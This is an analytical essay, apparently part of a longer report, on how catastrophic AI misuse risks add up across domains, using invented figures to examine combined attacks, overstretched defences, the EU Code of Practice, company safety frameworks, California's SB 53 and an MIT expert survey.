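This is good evidence that training seldom creates intent, but it is weaker evidence about people who already have the intent and are waiting for a better weapon. Returning fighters could always have used a knife or a vehicle, so most of them were not held back by a lack of means. A few newcomers would also matter, because at Righetti's rates three more people a year would roughly double the number who attempt an engineered epidemic. No survey or police record could reliably detect that change in advance.

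### Combined attacks and overstretched defences

The effects described so far change the number of attempts, but an attack can also do more harm when another has weakened the response to it. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) builds a general argument on this possibility. It argues that AI will cause several kinds of harm, that these harms will interact to make the result much worse than their sum in isolation, and that the result could be an existential catastrophe. The second claim amounts to saying that the interaction term is positive and large.

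Some of the interactions Bales describes involve particular pairs of harms. For example, a cyber attack might release information that helps other people build dangerous weapons. But Bales's main argument is that AI could reduce society's general capacity to cope. Unemployment and inequality could weaken governments, disinformation could make it harder to agree on what to do, and wealthy people could protect themselves from the damage and so lose interest in repairing it.

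Exhaustion is the most relevant of Bales's mechanisms for misuse. Responding to one attack takes staff, money and attention that another emergency may need. Bales compares this to Covid, which at its worst left British hospitals with little spare capacity. A series of disasters can also wear people down, so that they respond less well to the next one.

Bales aims to show that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to study, not that it is likely, and deliberately concentrates on cases where things go badly. That is a sensible way to look for dangers, but it can't establish whether interactions raise or lower the risk on average. Bales acknowledges that interactions can lower it, for instance if a dramatic accident leads to careful regulation that prevents other harms.

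Deliberately combining two attacks can add little to the expected deaths when each attack is unlikely to succeed. Suppose that a chemical attack kills 100 people, a cyber attack on hospitals kills 10, and both together kill 160 because the hospitals can't treat the chemical casualties. Neither attack can succeed without the assistant, and with its help each succeeds 10 per cent of the time, independently of the other. Without the 50 extra deaths from the combination, the two attempts cause an average of 10 + 1 = 11 deaths. Both succeed only 1 per cent of the time, so the extra deaths add 0.5 to the average, less than 5 per cent.

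If the cyber attack succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the separate figures sum to 10 + 9 = 19. Both attacks then succeed 9 per cent of the time, and the interaction adds 4.5 deaths, or about 24 per cent of that sum. Combined attacks therefore become a larger part of the total as one of the methods becomes reliable. Cyber attacks are the most likely to become reliable, because AI agents can do so much of the work. A group that had to divide a few skilled people between the two attacks might gain nothing from combining them, since each would be less likely to succeed.

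The parts of such an attack have occurred, but seldom together. The 2017 WannaCry cyber attack cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, by the official estimate that Bales cites. In May 2021, ransomware forced the Irish health service to shut down its computer systems during the Covid pandemic. The attackers in Ireland wanted money and had no part in causing the disease. These cases make it plausible that a cyber attack could hamper the response to an epidemic or a chemical release, but we can't tell from them how many more people would die, or whether a group intent on mass killing would make the effort to arrange both.

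Defences can also become overstretched even when attackers don't coordinate. Suppose the police can follow 20 serious leads a year and already have 12. An assistant that helps only with chemical weapons adds six, as does one that helps only with explosives, and the police can follow all 18 leads in either case. If the assistant helps with both, there are 24 leads and the police have to leave four unexamined. Two teams that each tested the effect of only one domain would find no problem.

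The same thing is much less likely to happen with catastrophes, because two independent ones would very rarely fall in the same year. Smaller cyber attacks are far more common. If they regularly put hospitals or emergency services out of action, a chemical attack could coincide with one by chance.

Defenders can expand their capacity too, partly with the same tools. Anthropic's investigators used Claude to analyse the large amounts of data from the 2025 espionage campaign. Governments and developers would also change their behaviour after a serious attack. If a chemical attack led a developer to tighten its safeguards in every dangerous field, a biological attack would become less likely.

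## What safety thresholds and laws do about the total

AI companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice commit to judging a model's total risk as well as each separate risk. Most other rules require less. State laws in California and New York define how much harm makes a risk catastrophic, and the leading AI companies set their own thresholds mainly one domain at a time. A model can therefore stay within its limit in every domain even though nobody has agreed to accept its total risk.

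### The European requirement

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* covers the most advanced models and requires every signatory to assess four "systemic risks": chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents, large-scale cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over a model. Signatories also have to look for other risks of similar scale. Conventional explosives are not among the four, though a company could add them.

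For each risk, the company estimates the probability and severity of harm and sets *risk tiers*, which are measurable levels of danger based mainly on what a model can do. For cyber attacks, one tier might be the ability to exploit known software flaws, and a higher tier might be the ability to break into well-defended networks without human help. At least one tier must be beyond the model's current abilities. The company must also describe the safeguards it would need at each tier.

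When the company decides whether a risk is acceptable, it has to leave a *safety margin* for improvements to the model after testing, abilities that tests miss, and safeguards that attackers get around. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company will accept a 1 per cent yearly chance of catastrophe in one domain but thinks the true risk could be twice its estimate. It would release the model only if it estimated the risk at 0.5 per cent or less.

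Measure 4.1 also requires the company to justify how its criteria ensure that each identified risk "and the overall systemic risk are acceptable". If they are not, the company can't go ahead until it adds safeguards or restricts access, and then repeats the assessment.

The measure gives no formula for the overall risk and leaves the method to each company. The Code lets companies express their estimates in words, such as "moderate" or "critical", or as ranges of probability and damage. A company can combine numerical estimates once it has decided how far the risks overlap, but to add a "moderate" biological risk to a "critical" cyber risk, it would first have to turn both into numbers.

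The Code's guidance on identifying risks covers whether one risk could trigger others and how many people might want to misuse the model. These are some of the facts a company would need to combine its risk estimates, but it could consider both and still have no way to combine them. The experts who chaired the drafting urged the EU's AI Office to keep supplementing the Code with guidance on how to comply. A method for combining risks would be a useful addition.

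### Four domains under one limit

A company might call the overall risk acceptable whenever each separate risk is acceptable. The requirement about overall risk would then be redundant, and the total risk could be far above the limit for any single risk.

Suppose a company limits the risk of catastrophic misuse to 1 per cent a year in each of four domains, and estimates the risk in each domain, taken alone, at 0.99 per cent. Each domain offers one method of attack, all four methods are equally dangerous, and every attacker has one attempt. Part of each estimate comes from specialists, who can use only one method. The rest comes from versatile attackers, who could use any of the four and are therefore counted in all four estimates, even though each can attack only once.

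| Share of each estimate that comes from versatile attackers (invented figures) | Sum | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.96% | 3.96% |
| Half | 3.96% | 2.48% |
| Nine-tenths | 3.96% | 1.29% |
| All | 3.96% | 0.99% |

The model passes all four separate tests in every row, but its total risk ranges from just under the limit for one domain to almost four times that limit. The tests can't show which row is correct, because that depends on who the attackers are. (The table adds yearly chances as if they were expected numbers of catastrophes, which makes little difference when the risks are this small.)

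A company that wanted to keep the total below 1 per cent without studying the attackers could limit each of the four domains to 0.25 per cent. But if the same people accounted for all four risks, the total would be only 0.25 per cent, and the company might be holding back a useful model for little benefit. Even with the stricter limit, the total could exceed 1 per cent, because an assistant's breadth might attract new attackers or give existing ones time for more attempts.

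Separate limits also make the permitted total depend on how a company lists the risks. The EU's list treats chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks as one risk, so a limit of 1 per cent per risk would allow 1 per cent for all four combined. A company that listed the four separately, with the same limit for each, could accept up to 4 per cent. A limit on the total would be the same however the company listed the risks.

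Safety margins protect less than they seem to if the same mistake affects every estimate. Suppose the company halves its limit in all four domains to allow for error, but each estimate relies on the same guess about how many people want to commit mass murder. If the true number is three times the guess, a risk estimated at 0.5 per cent is actually 1.5 per cent, and all four domains exceed their limits at once.

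### What the companies' own policies cover

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a policy that ties safeguards to what their models can do. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of weapon. It reaches the second if it could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones. The policy's other thresholds concern sabotage by AI systems and the automation of research. It has none for cyber attacks, although Anthropic bans accounts for cyber misuse.

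OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability, including cybersecurity and a combined area for biology and chemistry. It sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists nuclear and radiological capabilities only as a subject for research, because they did not yet meet the company's criteria for tracking. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI was already rewriting the framework by then, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

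OpenAI has a second policy for legal purposes, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May. According to OpenAI (2026), it describes how the company's practices align with the EU Code and California's law. The framework has risk tiers for the same four risks that the EU Code names.

Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks*, a summary of the policy, lists CBRN weapons, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation as the kinds of misuse the policy covers. In April 2026 the company added lower "tracked" levels in some domains to assess less extreme risks sooner, according to an update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025).

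| Policy | Chemical and biological | Radiological and nuclear | Cyber | Conventional explosives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not by name |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Yes | No | No | No |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Yes | Research only | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

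None of the three companies appears to set a numerical limit on the total. Most company policies have no clear limit even for a single risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored each of the 12 companies it reviewed below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. The review predates the 2026 revisions, but Anthropic's current thresholds still depend on terms such as "significantly help".

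Anthropic requires an overall risk assessment in the Risk Report it publishes every three to six months, which covers all its publicly available models. The report must also estimate the risk that remains from each threat after safeguards, and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic (2026) describes these reports as quantifying risk across all its deployed models. Adding risks across models raises the same problem as adding them across domains, because one attacker may be able to use several models but make only one attempt.

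Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry include a standard that would avoid some of this double counting. Once AI can automate or dramatically speed up the work of leading research teams, each developer should make a strong argument that no user or team will become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using its products or stealing its models. This standard covers a person's chance of causing a catastrophe by any method, so someone with four methods to choose from counts once. But it doesn't quantify "significantly", and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow the recommendations if other developers don't. The standard also doesn't account for the number of potential attackers. Raising each person's chance by one in 10,000 would be minor with ten attackers but serious with 1,000.

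### Harm from a single incident

California's SB 53 sets its threshold at more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, and New York's RAISE Act uses the same figures. OpenAI's governance framework also refers to a single incident, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

Laws have good reason to count each incident separately. If a law added up every loss connected with a widely used model, ordinary fraud could eventually pass $1 billion, and "catastrophic" would no longer identify the most serious dangers. But counting separately can miss a large total. One attack that killed 60 people would reach the threshold, but five separate attacks that killed 40 each would not, even though they would cause 200 deaths.

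The definition could also be hard to apply to combined attacks. Suppose a chemical attack kills 45 people and a cyber attack on nearby hospitals causes 10 more deaths among the injured. The 55 deaths count as catastrophic harm if the two attacks are one incident, but if they are separate, neither reaches the threshold by deaths alone. A company that assigns each type of attack to a different team may never consider the combination.

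These definitions set a threshold for severity but no maximum probability, so a company could assess four catastrophic risks separately without considering how likely it is that at least one will happen. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Regardless, a company cannot violate a commitment about total risk that it has not made.

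### The value of closing one route

Safeguards in one domain prevent less harm if attackers can move to another. Suppose an attacker who would do nothing without the assistant can choose among three methods, with expected harms of 3, 2 and 1 units per attempt. The attacker starts with the most harmful method, and the developer can block any method completely.

| Methods the developer closes (invented figures) | Harm saved if the attacker can't switch | Harm saved if the attacker can switch |
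|---|---|---|
| Only the worst | 3 | 1 |
| Only the second worst | 0 | 0 |
| The two worst | 3 | 2 |
| All three | 3 | 3 |

Suppose an attacker's worst method does 3 units of harm and the next worst does 2. Blocking the worst method prevents 3 units of harm if the attacker then gives up, but only 1 if the attacker switches to the next method.

Closing the second method also matters more once the first is closed. Closing only the second saves nothing, because this attacker would use the first, which is the worst method, anyway. Once the first is closed, closing the second saves another unit if the attacker can switch to it. An assessment made before the first set of safeguards could therefore undervalue the second set.

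If only a share s of attackers would switch to the second method, closing the worst method saves an average of 3 − 2s units per attacker. In START's data, at least 37.5 per cent of abandoned plots led to conventional ones. If the same share of attackers switched, closing the worst method would save 2.25 units per attacker, three-quarters of what it would save if none did.

Protecting the most dangerous domain first is still the best choice in this example, because closing either of the other methods alone saves nothing. But the developer should not claim the full 3 units unless it has evidence that attackers would give up entirely. It should then protect whichever method they would turn to next. People who give up on chemical or biological weapons often turn to bombs, and none of the companies' thresholds covers conventional explosives. This gap matters less when the weapon they gave up on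 could have killed thousands, since few bombs cause nearly as much harm.

Some safeguards work in every domain, so attackers can't avoid them by changing methods. Suppose a developer could halve the expected harm of all three methods instead of closing the worst one. The attacker would stay with the worst method, and its expected harm would fall from 3 units to 1.5 whether or not the attacker could switch. This would reduce expected harm more than closing the worst method only if more than three-quarters of attackers would switch when that method was closed. The evidence from hijackings and abandoned plots gives no reason to assume a share that high, so broad safeguards are a useful addition to strong protection in the worst domain rather than a substitute for it.

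Protection against theft is a broad safeguard because someone who steals a model can remove its restrictions in every field. In April 2026, Google DeepMind raised its security standard for misuse risks to guard against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (frontierrisk).

Attackers can also switch assistants. If another company's model helps just as much with the worst method, blocking that help in one model does not reduce the harm. Anthropic also says that overall risk depends on many developers, and that those with the weakest protections could set the pace for the industry. Its policy therefore allows a *marginal risk analysis*, an argument that a model adds relatively little risk because other companies' models pose similar dangers.

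The marginal argument can be true for every company and still misleading about the total. Suppose two assistants each let an attacker do 3 units of harm by the same method, and the attacker could do none without them. Withdrawing one assistant would prevent no harm, because the attacker could use the other, but withdrawing both would prevent all 3 units. Each company could therefore correctly report that its model adds no risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards weaken across the industry. Anthropic partly guards against this by promising to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, and by requiring its board and an oversight trust to approve any decision that relies heavily on the marginal argument.

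### Why the MIT survey's figures can't be added

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey that MIT published in June 2026, gives estimates for many more kinds of risk. The 272 experts surveyed considered 24 risks, ranging from loss of privacy to weapons. They answered in three rounds in late 2025 and could revise their ratings after reading one another's reasons. For each risk in their own field, they divided 100 per cent among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something intangible, such as democracy.

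The experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming companies and governments took no further measures specific to AI. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% |
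| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% |
| False information | 12.8% |

Adding 18 risks of at least 10 per cent each gives at least 180 per cent, which can't be a probability. If each were exactly 10 per cent and all were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85 per cent. But Saeri and colleagues did not ask about this combined chance, and they warn that the outcomes are probably correlated. The separate figures show only that the chance of at least one catastrophe is no lower than 21.5 per cent, the figure for dangerous capabilities.

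The sum isn't a reliable expected number of catastrophes either, because one event can count under several headings. Saeri and colleagues explain that an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could belong under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons". The figures for those two headings add up to 42.5 per cent. If events worth 14 percentage points were counted under both, the correct total for the two would be 28.5 per cent.

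Some headings describe causes of the risks listed under others. "Competitive dynamics" means that developers or states race one another and may release unsafe systems as a result. If a company in such a race released a model that someone then used for a devastating cyberattack, the attack could count under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks.

Different groups of experts rated different risks, so adding their estimates would combine the beliefs of people who may disagree about how fast AI will advance. Saeri and colleagues present the averages as summaries of belief, not as observed frequencies, and note that small changes to the definitions could move a risk above or below 10 per cent. They find the judgements broadly consistent with those on forecasting platforms, but only to within a factor of ten.

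The figure for weapons and cyberattacks is the most useful one for catastrophic misuse. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* puts cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons under this one heading, and the full study adds high-yield explosives. The experts therefore made one judgement about several domains together, in a world where AI could help with all of them. Their figure is closer to an estimate of the total than separate figures for each domain would be, although it also covers autonomous weapons and use by governments.

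A 21 per cent chance over five years equals about 4.6 per cent a year if the risk stays constant. With "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures, the experts put the five-year figure at 12 per cent, or about 2.5 per cent a year. Both are well above the 1 per cent limit in the invented example, even though the survey's definition of a catastrophe requires far more harm than California's. A future survey could ask each expert directly for the chance of at least one catastrophe from any cause.
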